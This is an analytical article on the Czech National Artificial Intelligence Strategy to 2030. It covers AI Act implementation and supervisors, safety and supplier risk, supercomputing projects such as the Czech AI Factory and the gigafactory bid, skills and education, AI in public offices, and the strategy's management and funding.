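# The Czech National Artificial Intelligence Strategy to 2030

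## Regulation, the AI Act and safety

### The Czech line on regulation

In 2019 the Czech government prepared an unofficial position paper for the EU on regulating AI. The paper mainly advised Europe not to overregulate the technology in advance and to rely on self-regulation and "soft law", meaning voluntary codes and standards that grow out of good practice. In April 2021 the European Commission instead proposed the AI Act, a binding regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Czech officials then began working on the text.

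The Czech government (Vláda ČR) recounts this history in an annex to its national AI strategy of July 2024, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030* (NAIS 2030). The high point came in the second half of 2022, when the Czech Republic held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, and the member states unanimously adopted a common position on the AI Act. According to a one-page guide from i-star.cz, the Czech government wanted a narrower definition of AI and a shorter list of high-risk systems, so that the rules would not be too strict. It later proposed delaying some of the duties by two years, until firms had enough guidance, but the other states refused. The government still wanted less regulation, as it had in 2019, but it now sought a narrower law with a later start rather than no law at all.

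NAIS 2030 has seven subject chapters, called key areas. Each has its own goals and one or more lead bodies, the public bodies responsible for it. The strategy presents AI regulation as a protection in one key area and a barrier in another. The deputy prime minister for digitalisation and the Government Council for Human Rights are responsible for key area 4, on ethics and law, which calls for binding and voluntary rules that protect individual rights and build public trust. The Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO) is responsible for key area 6, on industry, where the government calls AI a regulated sector because so many rules now affect it. The government says regulation is also an exceptional financial and practical barrier, above all for small and medium-sized firms, because neither the state nor firms have yet built up the capacity to cope with it.

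The annex repeats that sentence almost word for word but limits the barrier to small and medium-sized firms that develop high-risk systems. That is a much smaller group, and the narrower claim is easier to defend because the AI Act puts its heavy duties on high-risk systems. The main duty for an ordinary chatbot is disclosure.

Key area 4 warns against disproportionate requirements that would block useful technology, and key area 6 says that a friendly legal environment must not neglect safety, health and citizens' rights. But under key area 4, the state should also watch for places where Czech law may need to go beyond EU legislation, while the measures under the legal goal of key area 6 would add no duties for anyone. They provide advice, guides, room for testing and even venture capital for start-ups that build high-risk systems. Soft law, which was favoured in 2019, still has its own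 goal in key area 4, but now as a supplement to binding rules.

The AI Act leaves the member states a set of jobs, and NAIS 2030 has a typical measure for each of the main ones. (A typical measure is a kind of action, with no date, budget or responsible person attached.)

| Job for the state under the AI Act | Typical measure in NAIS 2030 | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Name supervisory authorities and give them staff and money | Monitor and secure enough people, equipment and funds for the enforcing bodies | Key area 4, goal 2 |
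| Make conformity assessment possible | Secure capacity for certifying AI systems | Key area 6, goal 4 |
| Help small firms comply | Targeted advice and clear guides to the new duties | Key area 6, goal 4 |
| Set up a regulatory sandbox | Supervised testing in real market conditions | Key area 6, goal 4 |

Three of the four rows fall under the industry chapter, so the strategy treats most of the state's work on the AI Act as a service to firms. The first row is the most expensive and also the one where the government admits to weakness, since its list of national shortcomings includes a lack of civil servants who could put AI legislation into practice.

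### From the implementation plan to a Czech law

On 28 May 2025, ten months after the strategy, the government approved a plan for implementing the AI Act. *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025), a press release from the Czech standardisation agency ČAS, sets out who does what.

MPO coordinates the effort, drafts the Czech AI law and sets up a competence centre for AI in e-government. The Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ), until now mainly a regulator of phone and internet operators, becomes the market surveillance authority and checks that companies follow the Act.

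Conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the plan, independent organisations do the assessing. The standards office ÚNMZ decides which organisations are competent, reports them to the European Commission and supervises them. ÚNMZ may not certify systems itself or sell advice, which makes sense because it could otherwise end up judging its own customers. The AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, carry out the assessment themselves. ČAS, however, gives the impression that every high-risk system must go through an outside body, and its examples include CV-sorting software.

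ČAS is responsible for the sandbox, where firms and researchers can test AI systems under regulators' supervision. It signed a memorandum with the Czech AI Association to help build the sandbox. ČAS director Zdeněk Veselý hopes for results in industries where the country has long experience, such as car making. The release does not explicitly assign anyone to guide small firms, but ČTÚ has since taken on that task.

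The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities. The Czech Republic missed the deadline, with only a government plan and no statute in place. Elections that autumn then brought in a new government, and the EU began revising the Act.

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025. The reason, as epravo.cz (2026) explains, was that the technical standards and guidance firms need in order to comply were not ready on the schedule the Act had assumed. Parliament approved the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch (2026). The Prague lawyer Dohnal (2026), in *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic*, sets out the new calendar:

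- Most bans on unacceptable practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and the delay does not touch them.
- Transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.
- Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or credit scoring, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
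- Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

In *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, the Lupa.cz journalist Sedlák credits the delay largely to Czech negotiators. Prague had asked for something similar before, without success. But the missing standards were a problem for every member state, and the Commission proposed the delay, so Sedlák probably gives the negotiators too much credit.

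The delay helps the Czech state as much as Czech firms. ÚNMZ and the future assessment bodies gain more than a year before anyone needs them for high-risk systems. The delay does not change the rules already in force. In August 2026, companies had to follow the transparency rules, and a breach could cost them up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized firms). Dohnal points out, however, that Czech law still had no adaptation act, and therefore neither supervisory authorities nor a procedure for penalties. Týden.cz's *Konec tajení umělé inteligence* (2026) reported that national authorities were gaining the power to impose such fines, which may have been true in most countries but was not yet true in Czechia.

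ČTÚ did not wait for the statute. Its new AI department opened on 1 September 2026 (Sedlák, *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz*), with Anna Hroudová as its head (Fišer, 2026, *ČTÚ začne dohlížet na umělou inteligenci*). ČTÚ's leaflet for the public, *AI Act v ČR*, opens by sympathising with people's aversion to regulation, which is unusual for a regulator. It gives the office's motto as protection, not bullying, and describes the staff as "guides", not bailiffs. It also describes the national law as minimal, with "absolutely no gold plating", meaning no national rules added to the EU ones.

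The leaflet also makes a business case for the rules, and it is stronger than the one in NAIS 2030. According to the leaflet, firms that comply are protected from rivals who cheat, and a single set of requirements opens a market of 450 million customers. If this is right, key areas 4 and 6 conflict less, because 27 different regimes would be harder for a small exporter to deal with than one strict regime.

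Czech policy now follows key area 6 in not going beyond EU law. The shadow cabinet of ODS, now in opposition, also wants the AI Act in minimal form, without national additions, and the sandbox as soon as possible. ODS is the party of Petr Fiala, who was prime minister when the government adopted NAIS 2030. Neither the government nor the opposition visibly supports the measure in key area 4 to look for gaps that Czech law should fill.

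The cabinet approved the adaptation bill on 9 November 2026. On the eve of the meeting, Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) reported that MPO put the cost at more than CZK 207 million up to 2028, with at least 24 new posts at ČTÚ. Two disputes over the text were still open at that point. In its announcement, MPO (2026) confirms ČTÚ as the main supervisor and says that the law will introduce the sandbox. The bill also lets the supervisor first call on a firm to correct a breach. If the firm does so, the supervisor will not open proceedings against it.

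A warning under that last provision is a sensible response to a small firm that forgot to label its chatbot. It is less obviously right when the harm can't be undone, such as when an unlawful system has already rejected a job applicant. MPO says ČTÚ *may* issue a call to repair, so the provision's effect will depend largely on how ČTÚ uses it.

After cabinet approval, the bill still has to go through parliament. Fifteen months after the EU deadline, the country therefore had a supervisory department and a budget estimate, but no law yet for the department to enforce. ČAS had been responsible for the sandbox since May 2025, but in November 2026 the ministry was still saying that the law would introduce it. The plan for the sandbox may also have changed. NAIS 2030 described a space where some legal duties would be limited or temporarily suspended. MPO now describes a controlled environment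 where firms try a product before release, with an office supervising and helping throughout, and does not mention suspending any duties.

### Safety, security and suppliers

NÚKIB (the National Cyber and Information Security Agency) and MPO lead key area 5. Czech has one word, *bezpečnost*, for both safety and security, so the government uses the English terms in this area to distinguish them. Safety means that a system works properly in normal use and poses no unreasonable risk even when misused. Security means protection against unlawful or harmful activity, including activity that could damage privacy or democratic institutions. Developers should make systems "secure by design", considering security throughout development, starting with the first sketch, and "secure by default", with initial settings that are already secure.

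The reasoning behind this is mostly about cybersecurity. AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the sensors, networks, data centres and software they rely on. They also add their own, since an attacker can tamper with the data or the model, and small changes in the input can cause large errors in the output. The remedy is the structured approach that any IT system needs before deployment.

The strategy's treatment of safety is sound but incomplete. It covers systems that fail because of attacks or bad data, but not systems that run exactly as built and still do something their developers never intended. The measures have a similar emphasis. Of the six typical measures under this goal, two concern safe operation, namely methodological support for developing AI safely and regular checks of AI outputs with correction of errors. The other four cover resilience to cyber threats, the use of AI for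 defence and cybersecurity, the sharing of good practice, and Czech participation in international debate.

Economic security gets twice as many, twelve. The worry is that Czech firms and offices depend on components and services from abroad, and that hostile states or companies could use that dependence, or simply walk off with the technology. Vláda ČR lists foreign microprocessors and graphics cards among the threats to Czech AI, along with the fact that large language models come mostly from outside the EU. The measures fall roughly into three groups:

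- On suppliers, the state should assess how far small and medium-sized firms depend on large providers, risky providers and non-EU countries.
- On investment, it should keep an overview of AI companies, screen foreign investments in them over the long term, and warn the private sector about risky ones.
- On leakage, it should review the existing tools against unwanted technology transfer, assess the risks regularly, and teach firms and universities to recognise illegitimate attempts to get hold of their know-how.

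Much of this is awareness-raising. Screening is the strongest measure because it can stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a Czech AI company, but it can't do much about the more common case, in which a Czech company rents a foreign model. In March 2026, the government's commissioner for AI still listed dependence on foreign technology among the country's weaknesses, and put the rivalry between Europe and American big tech on the opening slide of *AI jako priorita vlády* (Kačena, 2026).

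In July 2025 NÚKIB issued a warning about the products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and the government barred public offices from using its services. This is the best-known Czech decision on a particular AI product. The concern was that DeepSeek has to cooperate with the Chinese state, which could therefore obtain information that Czech officials typed into the chatbot. This is the supplier risk described in key area 5, and the state acted on it quickly. The decision was also fairly easy, since the product was free and had many substitutes. The objection would have applied regardless of the model's capabilities.

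### Frontier models

NAIS 2030 barely addresses risks from the capabilities of AI models themselves. It mentions frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, in its overview of international politics. There Vláda ČR describes the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom and the Bletchley Declaration, in which the participants agreed on a common approach to AI's opportunities and risks. The EU signed the declaration, but the Czech Republic did not sign it in its own name. The word "frontier" appears once more in the annex, in a passage on economics that describes how industry has overtaken universities in building such models.

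The strategy's goals and typical measures do not cover evaluating frontier models or alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In key area 5, "loss of control" refers to the possibility that the country loses control of part of its supply chain. The annex's pages on security cover phishing, malicious code and the use of AI in cyber defence.

A few measures are related to frontier safety. The strategy calls for publicly funded AI projects to meet high standards of safety and resilience, and for Czech representatives to take part in international debates on AI security and in writing standards. Both could be read broadly enough to include frontier safety, but no measure explicitly requires work on it.

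The strategy's list of Czech actors also includes no group that works on alignment, although the Alignment of Complex Systems research group had already been working at Charles University in Prague since 2022. The list does include universities, start-ups, associations, a project against disinformation and an initiative for teaching children about AI.

There is a respectable case for leaving the supervision of frontier models to the EU. No Czech company trains them, so the state has no domestic developers to supervise. The AI Act makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the omnibus has strengthened that office further, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). Expertise is also scarce and expensive. A state that needs 24 new posts to enforce the basic rules would struggle to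 hire people who can test the world's most advanced models, and those people would do more good in Brussels, where developers have to listen to them.

Although the EU now supervises AI models, Czechia still needs to understand them itself. Czech ministries, hospitals and power companies will rely on foreign models whoever supervises them, and if a model can break into computer networks, NÚKIB has to know that from its own work. Czechia has also influenced EU law. It brokered the Council's position in 2022 and pushed for the delay that came in 2026, so it could also push on frontier safety if it had people who knew the subject. Key area 5 states the ambition of a leading role in setting technological and security standards for AI, which is hard to reconcile with having no view on the systems where those standards matter most.

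The first argument seems right about enforcement, since a Czech copy of the AI Office would waste money. The second argument is stronger on expertise, mainly because building it would cost so little. A few specialists at NÚKIB and some research grants would be enough to start with, and neither would burden small firms.

Since 2024 the government has shown little sign of moving this way. Kačena's programme of March 2026 covers talent, infrastructure, start-ups, health care and public administration, but has no item on frontier risk. It lists "non-bureaucratic" implementation of the AI Act under support for domestic firms. The cabinet created a Government Council for AI on the day it approved the adaptation bill. According to MPO, the council will concentrate on the use of AI in public administration, smaller companies and start-ups.

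## Computing capacity, skills and public administration

Four of the seven key areas in NAIS 2030 are about building capacity. Key area 1 covers research and the computers it needs, key area 2 education, key area 3 skills for the labour market, and key area 7 the state's own use of AI. The government has more direct control over these areas than over regulation, because public money funds most of the schools, offices and supercomputers, while most of the rules come from the EU.

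### Computing and research

The main Czech research computer is Karolina, at the IT4Innovations national supercomputing centre in Ostrava. In the strategy's annex, the Czech government describes it as the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the EU, and the strategy lists excellent computing infrastructure among the country's strengths. The country also belongs to the consortium behind LUMI, a larger machine in Finland. Both computers are part of EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers.

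The annex reports that Czechia ranked 46th of 62 countries for infrastructure in the 2023 Global AI Index, compiled by the British media company Tortoise. That was its worst result in any of the index's seven categories, and it ranked 34th overall. The consultancy Oxford Insights rated Czechia more favourably in its own index, giving the country's data and infrastructure 75.55 points out of 100, just below the Western European average. Oxford Insights measures how ready governments are to use AI and counts the availability of data alongside hardware, which may explain part of the difference. The government reports both results but doesn't try to reconcile them.

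Later statements fit the lower ranking better. IT4Innovations' *Czech AI Factory launches* (2026) cites the country's lack of specialised AI infrastructure as a reason for its newest project. The government's AI commissioner, Lukáš Kačena, said in June 2026 that research teams, universities, start-ups and public bodies were all constrained by limited computing power, according to Týden.cz's *Vláda schválila projekt podpory vybudování AI Gigafactory v Česku* (2026). IT4Innovations and Kačena were both arguing for new machines, so they had a motive to stress the shortage. But even according to key area 1, capacity has to grow before Czech researchers can train the newest models.

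The government's Council for Research, Development and Innovation leads key area 1. Its cheapest measure is to open every publicly funded data and computing centre to AI research, development and innovation, and to publicise this access. The wording is broad enough to include start-ups. The measure would help groups that have no access now, but more users would have to share the same machines.

Another measure supports foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) optimised for Czech conditions. The government doesn't say who should train them or how good they need to be. The leading foreign models already write decent Czech, so the better argument for a domestic model is that a government office could run it on its own computers and know what it was trained on. Adapting a foreign model with downloadable weights would give much of the same control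 for far less money, so a small country should probably start there.

The measures for researchers respond to a shortage of people. AI Chairs are funded posts for excellent Czech or foreign scientists and their research groups. A national virtual AI centre would concentrate people and equipment, and a national competence centre would help put results into practice. The annex shows the need for the competence centre. Publicly funded AI projects had produced almost 3,500 results, including 1,378 conference papers and nearly 1,000 journal articles, but only 336 pieces of software and 214 prototypes or working samples.

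The biggest step since 2024 is the Czech AI Factory, one of a network of EuroHPC centres that combine a supercomputer with expert help for users. The Czech bid succeeded in October 2025 and, according to the Czech Technical University in Prague, ČVUT (2026), came first in the selection. The project formally began in May 2026 and runs until the end of April 2029, as FIT VUT's *Czech AI Factory (CZAI)* records. IT4Innovations coordinates six institutions, including Charles University and a private research institute for neurodegenerative disorders.

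A new supercomputer called KarolAIna will be at its centre. ČVUT (2025) reported plans for about 340 AI chips with a combined speed of 850 petaflops (850 million billion operations per second) in common AI calculations. The acquisition budget is EUR 11.25 million. About half of the project's money goes on buying and running the machine, and the rest pays for services such as data management, training and advice. This split seems sensible, because a small manufacturer with no AI staff can't do much with computing time alone.

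The AI Factory also carries out other parts of key area 1. Charles University is to develop text, speech, vision and multimodal models for Czech and other languages, which is close to what the strategy asked for. The consortium resembles the virtual national centre because it joins existing teams without moving them into one building. Its funding lasts three years, whereas AI Chairs were meant to give researchers more permanent support. In March 2026 Kačena still listed weak support for AI research and the departure of talent among the country's problems.

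Other additions at Ostrava are less useful for AI. The strategy had expected the VLQ quantum computer in 2024, but IT4Innovations inaugurated it in September 2025, according to its news page *Artificial intelligence can recognise when someone is having an epileptic seizure*. Barbora NG, a smaller cluster described in Sedlák's *Česko má nový superpočítač*, has no graphics cards, the chips used for most AI training.

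Czech users will also get access to LUMI-AI, LUMI's successor in Finland. IT4Innovations' *Česko získá přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších evropských superpočítačů pro umělou inteligenci* (2026) gives its expected performance in AI work as about ten times LUMI's. The Czech contribution is just under 2% of the contract's value, according to Týden.cz's *Čeští vědci a firmy budou mít přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších AI* (2026). It presumably buys a similarly small share of the machine's capacity, which can still be useful for occasional large training runs.

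The proposed gigafactory is a much larger venture. The EU is holding a contest for up to seven very large AI data centres, and e15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory* identifies the Czech candidate as České Radiokomunikace's project at Zbraslav, on the edge of Prague. The cabinet backed the bid on 22 June 2026. The company would own and run the centre and carry the financial risk, while the state would commit to using part of its capacity.

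| Project | Total cost | Czech public money | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech AI Factory, with KarolAIna | Nearly CZK 1 billion | About half | May 2026 to April 2029 | IT4Innovations |
| LUMI-AI | EUR 387.8 million (over CZK 9.3 billion) | EUR 7.37 million (about CZK 178 million) | Operation from the second half of 2027 | Týden.cz |
| Gigafactory at Zbraslav | About CZK 100 billion | About CZK 15 billion, with CZK 2.5 billion in the first phase | First-phase payments from 2028 to 2032, if the bid wins | Týden.cz |

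The state is mostly a customer of the gigafactory, paying in advance. The first phase alone would cost an average of CZK 500 million a year, whereas IT4Innovations had CZK 337.7 million for all its activities in 2025, according to Sedlák's *Provoz národních superpočítačů loni vyšel na 330 milionů. Chystá se nákup nových*. The purchase makes sense only if ministries, hospitals and universities have enough work for the machines by 2028, and the state's record in adopting AI gives little reason to be confident that they will.

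The plan may already have been scaled back. In May 2026 ČVUT reported that the project was dragging on, money was short and the ambitions would probably have to be reduced. The EU will match the first Czech commitment of CZK 2.5 billion, or roughly EUR 100 million. Larger projects can get EUR 200 million from the EU in the first phase, according to Týden.cz's *EU vyhlásila soutěž až na sedm gigafactory pro AI v Evropě* (2026), so the Czech bid looks more like one for the smaller-centre category. The call was due to close on 12 November 2026, with a result expected around the end of the year.

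Sedlák reports in *Obří české AI datacentrum bude používat servery vyrobené v Pardubicích* that České Radiokomunikace has meanwhile found a partner and plans to use servers made in Pardubice and software from Prague and Brno. That would give Czech industry a share of the work. The servers' chips would still come from abroad, so the project would reduce the country's dependence on foreign data centres more than its dependence on foreign hardware.

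### Schools, universities and retraining

At the end of 2023, Czech universities had 13 degree programmes focused on AI, five of them taught in English. The programmes had 1,088 students, 50 of them doctoral, and 225 graduates, six of them with doctorates. Six new PhDs is very few for a country that wants to be a leading European research centre, even allowing for people who come to AI through mathematics or general computer science.

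The wider workforce is also short of ICT specialists, who made up 4.3% of the measured population aged 15 to 74 in 2023. The target for 2030 is 7%, so the share would have to grow by more than 60% in seven years. The annex gives 4.5% for 2022, which means the share was falling if the two figures are comparable. Only 10.9% of the specialists were women, the lowest share in the EU, so recruiting more women is the most obvious way to increase the total.

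The position is better for basic digital skills. About 69% of people aged 16 to 74 had them in 2023, and the target is 80%. The government writes that reaching the target requires a rise of 20 percentage points, but the gap is about 11.

Some schoolteachers were already using AI before the strategy was adopted. A 2023 survey by Palacký University and Microsoft's Czech education division found that a third of primary and secondary teachers used AI in their teaching, mostly to generate texts, translate and prepare tests. Nearly half called it a great helper, and almost as many agreed that pupils use it, or will use it, to cheat.

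The education ministry and the National Pedagogical Institute lead key area 2. Their main instrument is the framework curriculum, the national document from which each school writes its own teaching programme. The revised version is to bring AI into individual subjects as part of pupils' digital competence, so that a history teacher would cover it as well as a computing teacher. Schools are also to get guidance, and the ministry is to test what works in the classroom. The school inspectorate would report on the new computing curriculum once every four years, which allows for one report, perhaps two, before the strategy ends in 2030 and leaves very little time to act on them.

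Teachers need to understand AI tools before they can teach with them, so the strategy calls for changes to teacher training degrees and more courses for working teachers, with practical exercises and discussion of law, ethics and security. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey, describes the main project so far, called AIDIG. It began in 2024 and has a budget of CZK 100 million. The National Pedagogical Institute uses it to help schools apply the EU framework for teachers' digital skills. AI is only one of the project's subjects, along with cybersecurity, digital well-being, and financial and media literacy.

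The non-profit initiative AI dětem ("AI for Children") offers materials for primary and secondary schools. By February 2024, 950 schools in Czechia and Slovakia had shown interest in them. The OECD puts the initiative's funding at about CZK 2 million, a fiftieth of AIDIG's budget, so the state could probably expand it cheaply if the materials are good.

Universities are supposed to add AI to all their degree programmes, including law, psychology and sociology. Some had changed their rules before the strategy came out. Masaryk University published a position on AI in teaching in April 2023, ČVUT issued fairly detailed guidelines, and the business faculty of the Prague University of Economics and Business decided to replace bachelor's theses with projects. The last change is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on catching students who let a chatbot write for them.

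For people who have left school, the strategy relies on microcredentials, which are certificates for short courses covering one or a few related skills. Universities would design some of these courses at employers' request, and the education ministry would help build a public register of the certificates and a portal listing the courses. Short courses can change much faster than a three-year degree, which is important in AI. But employers have to know what a certificate is worth, and they can't learn that from the register alone.

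The labour ministry is responsible for key area 3 and for retraining. Under the strategy, labour offices should train their career advisers about emerging jobs, develop a network of training centres and offer courses to people at risk of digital exclusion, such as older people, people with disabilities and residents of remote areas. Libraries would teach people to handle information and recognise manipulation.

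The ministry's largest programme is older than NAIS 2030. Since 2023 people have been able to claim up to 82% of the cost of a digital course, with a limit of about CZK 50,000 per person over three years. They can find the courses, including some on AI, on the platform Jsem v kurzu ("I'm in a course"). The OECD puts the budget at CZK 2 billion, enough for 40,000 people if each claims the maximum. The money comes from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund, which makes its last payments in 2026, so the state will need another source if it wants to continue at this scale.

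A subsidy like this probably works best for people who already know what they want to learn. They have to find a course, apply and pay at least 18% of the cost themselves. People the strategy describes as digitally excluded are the least likely to do so, and the advisers and training centres matter more to them than the allowance.

It is also hard to know what to teach. The government expects soft skills, such as communication, to be harder to replace than routine work, and wants courses to include them. But according to the annex, experts in 2018 considered creativity and language skills relatively safe from automation, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, then proved them wrong. The advice on soft skills rests on the same kind of judgement. According to the strategy's model, most skills in the Czech labour market could technically be replaced within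 five years, so revising the courses regularly is probably more useful than settling on any particular list of safe skills.

Kačena's March 2026 plans add special programmes for AI talent and easier visas for AI and digital specialists. The visas could help sooner than any curriculum change, because a foreign engineer can start work within months, while a child who starts school under a new curriculum won't reach the labour market before the late 2030s.

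### AI in public offices

The interior ministry, which leads key area 7, examined the state's readiness for AI in 2023 and found it rather low. Offices lacked money and motivation, still worked with paper, and had to run long tenders under pressure to choose the lowest price. Nobody had settled who would be responsible when a system made a mistake. The labour ministry already had a chatbot that explained pandemic support, the health ministry had a virtual nurse called Anežka on its website and used AI in personnel work, and the emergency services also used AI.

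Small public offices have the most difficulty adopting AI. Czechia has more than 6,000 municipalities, many with only a few hundred inhabitants, and villages of that size can't run a tender for an AI system or maintain one. The strategy suggests that the state could buy and operate services centrally and provide them to smaller bodies. This would replace many small tenders with a few large ones and give villages the same tools as cities. However, a bad purchase would affect every office using the service, so the competence of the central buyer matters a great deal.

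Officials can use free chatbots without waiting for a tender, and they may paste in personal data or internal documents. The strategy calls for guidelines on freely available tools, including rules on data, and separately for giving staff basic AI tools. Providing these tools may well do more for data protection than the guidelines. Clerks facing a deadline may ignore a list of prohibitions, but they have little reason to use a public chatbot if they already have a good approved assistant.

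Under the strategy, a responsible official should also check what an AI system produces, and people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to reach a human directly. The AI Act already requires disclosure for chatbots but doesn't give their users a general right to human contact, so the strategy goes further than the EU rules on this point. Human contact is valuable to people whose cases don't fit the standard options, but it costs money because offices have to keep enough staff to answer.

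The most difficult problem is legal. According to Vláda ČR, procedural rules often require a form of action that an automated decision can't satisfy. The strategy gives no example, but under the Czech Administrative Procedure Code, authorised officials carry out the steps in a proceeding, and a written decision must bear the name and signature of such an official. For a benefit with fixed criteria, software could compare an applicant's income with the limit, calculate the amount and write the decision in seconds, but the text would have no legal force until an authorised official adopted it.

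An office can get around this without changing the law by having AI prepare drafts for an official to check and sign. This saves time on reading and writing and meets the strategy's requirement for human checks. But officials still limit how quickly the office can work. Checking every draft properly uses up much of the time saved, and officials who sign two hundred a day without reading them provide no real check.

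Full automation requires amending either the general code or the laws on particular proceedings. Amending the laws on particular proceedings seems safer, because Parliament could begin with simple decisions in the applicant's favour, where nobody loses much if the software is wrong, and leave refusals and decisions that require discretion to people. Under EU data protection law, a national law that permits fully automated decisions with legal effects must also protect the rights of the person concerned.

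NAIS 2030 prepares for such changes but doesn't choose between these routes. It asks offices to map the legal obstacles, study foreign laws, analyse which proceedings are suitable and revise the statutes accordingly. It also asks them to identify services in which the state must not use AI on citizens. The goal of having an official check outputs is in some tension with the goal of removing rules that hinder automation. The state could resolve this by matching the amount of checking to the harm a mistake would do.

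The deployments since 2024 mostly avoid this problem because they don't issue decisions. The OECD lists tools for access to digital services, emergency response and the analysis of legislation. For legislation, the strategy had called for AI that proofreads draft laws, finds legal definitions and improves searches in the electronic collection of laws. A lawyer can catch a mistake in this work before it affects anyone.

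A voicebot for the emergency number 112 carries more risk, because a misunderstood address can lead to a death. IT4Innovations and Brno University of Technology developed it for the fire service and presented it at the launch of the Czech AI Factory in May 2026, by which time testing in the 112 environment had begun. It talks to callers, collects basic information and passes it to an operator. It could be very useful when a large accident produces hundreds of calls at once. The most important thing to test is how it copes with callers who are panicking, injured or speaking poor Czech.

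Despite these examples, the commissioner, Kačena, still described the state's adoption of AI as weak in March 2026. His plan, which doesn't mention procedural law, includes central coordination, shared templates and know-how, pilot projects in important areas of administration, and a central repository from which offices could take AI models, code and data pipelines.

The repository would suit ministries and large cities that have their own developers. It would be less useful to village authorities, which need a finished service that someone else runs, as the strategy proposed in 2024.

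## Management, money and results since 2024

### From a sentence to a project

A typical measure in NAIS 2030 creates no commitments until an institution turns it into a project with an owner, a cost, a deadline and a definite output, such as an amended law, a grant programme or a digital service. The Action Plan lists these projects. The government promised to update it regularly so that the projects could change with the technology while the strategy stayed general.

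AI Chairs, the funded posts for leading scientists in key area 1, are a useful example. Vláda ČR sets out eight stages for every project. If the Czech Science Foundation, which funds basic research, offered to run the chairs, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Who acts | What it could mean for AI Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft the project | Owner | The foundation proposes a number of posts and estimates the cost |
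| 2. Discuss it | Owner and lead body, in a working group | Research experts debate the conditions |
| 3. Approve it | Lead body and AI Committee | Both accept the proposal |
| 4. Enter it in the catalogue | Lead body | The entry lists the timetable, money and milestones |
| 5. Check it | Lead body and AI Committee | They review the entry before work starts |
| 6. Carry it out | Owner and any partners | The foundation holds a competition and pays the winners |
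| 7. Report on it | Owner, lead body and AI Committee | The foundation reports how many posts it has filled |
| 8. Close it | Owner, lead body and AI Committee | The funding ends, or the posts become permanent |

The project is most likely to stall at the start. The Council for Research, Development and Innovation, which leads key area 1, advises the government but doesn't run grant competitions, and the strategy has no budget of its own. The Council therefore has to persuade another institution to take on the posts and find the money for them. This is harder for a chair than for a handbook or a conference, because a good scientist won't move to Brno for a post that may disappear with next year's budget.

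Timing is another obstacle. New projects enter the Action Plan only once a year, through the implementation plans of Digital Czechia, the government's general digitalisation programme. These plans must go to the cabinet by 30 June. If the foundation had volunteered in autumn 2024, its project could have reached the cabinet in June 2025 and the state budget in 2026. Missing the June round would have delayed the project by another year, when the strategy had only about six years to run.

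### The AI Committee and the Action Plan

The AI Committee, which dates from 2019, decides which projects go into the plan. A senior MPO official chairs it, and most of the lead bodies sit in its eight-member presidium. The committee also has 22 ordinary members, including other ministries, research funders and business associations. Trade unions, the research network AICZECHIA and the Czech AI Association attend as permanent guests without a vote. The committee has to meet at least twice a year.

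Seven working groups, one for each key area, are supposed to do the detailed work under the lead bodies. Another group, chaired by MPO, coordinates them, and an MPO department prepares the committee's meetings.

The government calls the committee an advisory and coordinating body in one chapter of the strategy and the main managing and decision-making body in another. The first description seems more accurate. The committee can reject a weak project, but its chair is a civil servant and can't order the education or interior ministry to pay for a good one.

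When the government adopted the strategy, Czech Daily reported that periodic action plans, a key element of the strategy, would detail new grant programmes and other initiatives. In March 2026, the OECD policy database's entry, *National AI Strategy of the Czech Republic 2030*, still listed the plan for 2025 as awaiting approval. By then the June 2025 deadline had passed and a new government had taken office.

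It is unclear whether the cabinet has approved the plan since. MPO's summary of the committee's meeting on 1 December 2026 lists the gigafactory, the sandbox, AI in education and two grant programmes, but not the Action Plan. The summary is short, so this omission is only weak evidence that the plan is still unapproved.

Work has gone ahead anyway. The Czech AI Factory resulted from a European competition, and ČTÚ's new department was created to meet duties under the AI Act. Both have funding and a responsible body without the Action Plan. The measures that need the plan most are those with no EU deadline or existing programme, probably including AI Chairs. Without a public list of projects and costs, outsiders cannot easily tell which measures the ministries are working on and which they have dropped.

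### Where the money comes from

NAIS 2030 relies on four sources of money: the budgets of individual ministries, the National Recovery Plan (the Czech share of the EU's post-pandemic fund), programmes run directly by the EU, and EU structural funds. Only the first is fully under Czech control. The recovery money runs out in 2026, and the main EU programmes named in the strategy belong to a budget period that ends in 2027. Successor programmes will probably follow, but in 2024 nobody could guarantee that they would pay for a scientist's post in 2029.

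The EU programmes that the government is partly counting on also award much of their money by competition, and Czech applicants have often failed to win it. The government lists their fairly low success rate in Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, the EU's research and digital programmes, among the country's weaknesses.

The Czech government takes its figures for past spending from a 2023 analysis by the Technology Centre Prague, a research-policy organisation. The analysis found that public funders had put CZK 11.44 billion into AI-related projects since 2017. About CZK 2 billion went to basic research on AI and a similar amount to applied research. The remaining CZK 7.4 billion, roughly, went to projects that were not mainly about AI research and development, so the total is nearly three times what the state spent on developing AI.

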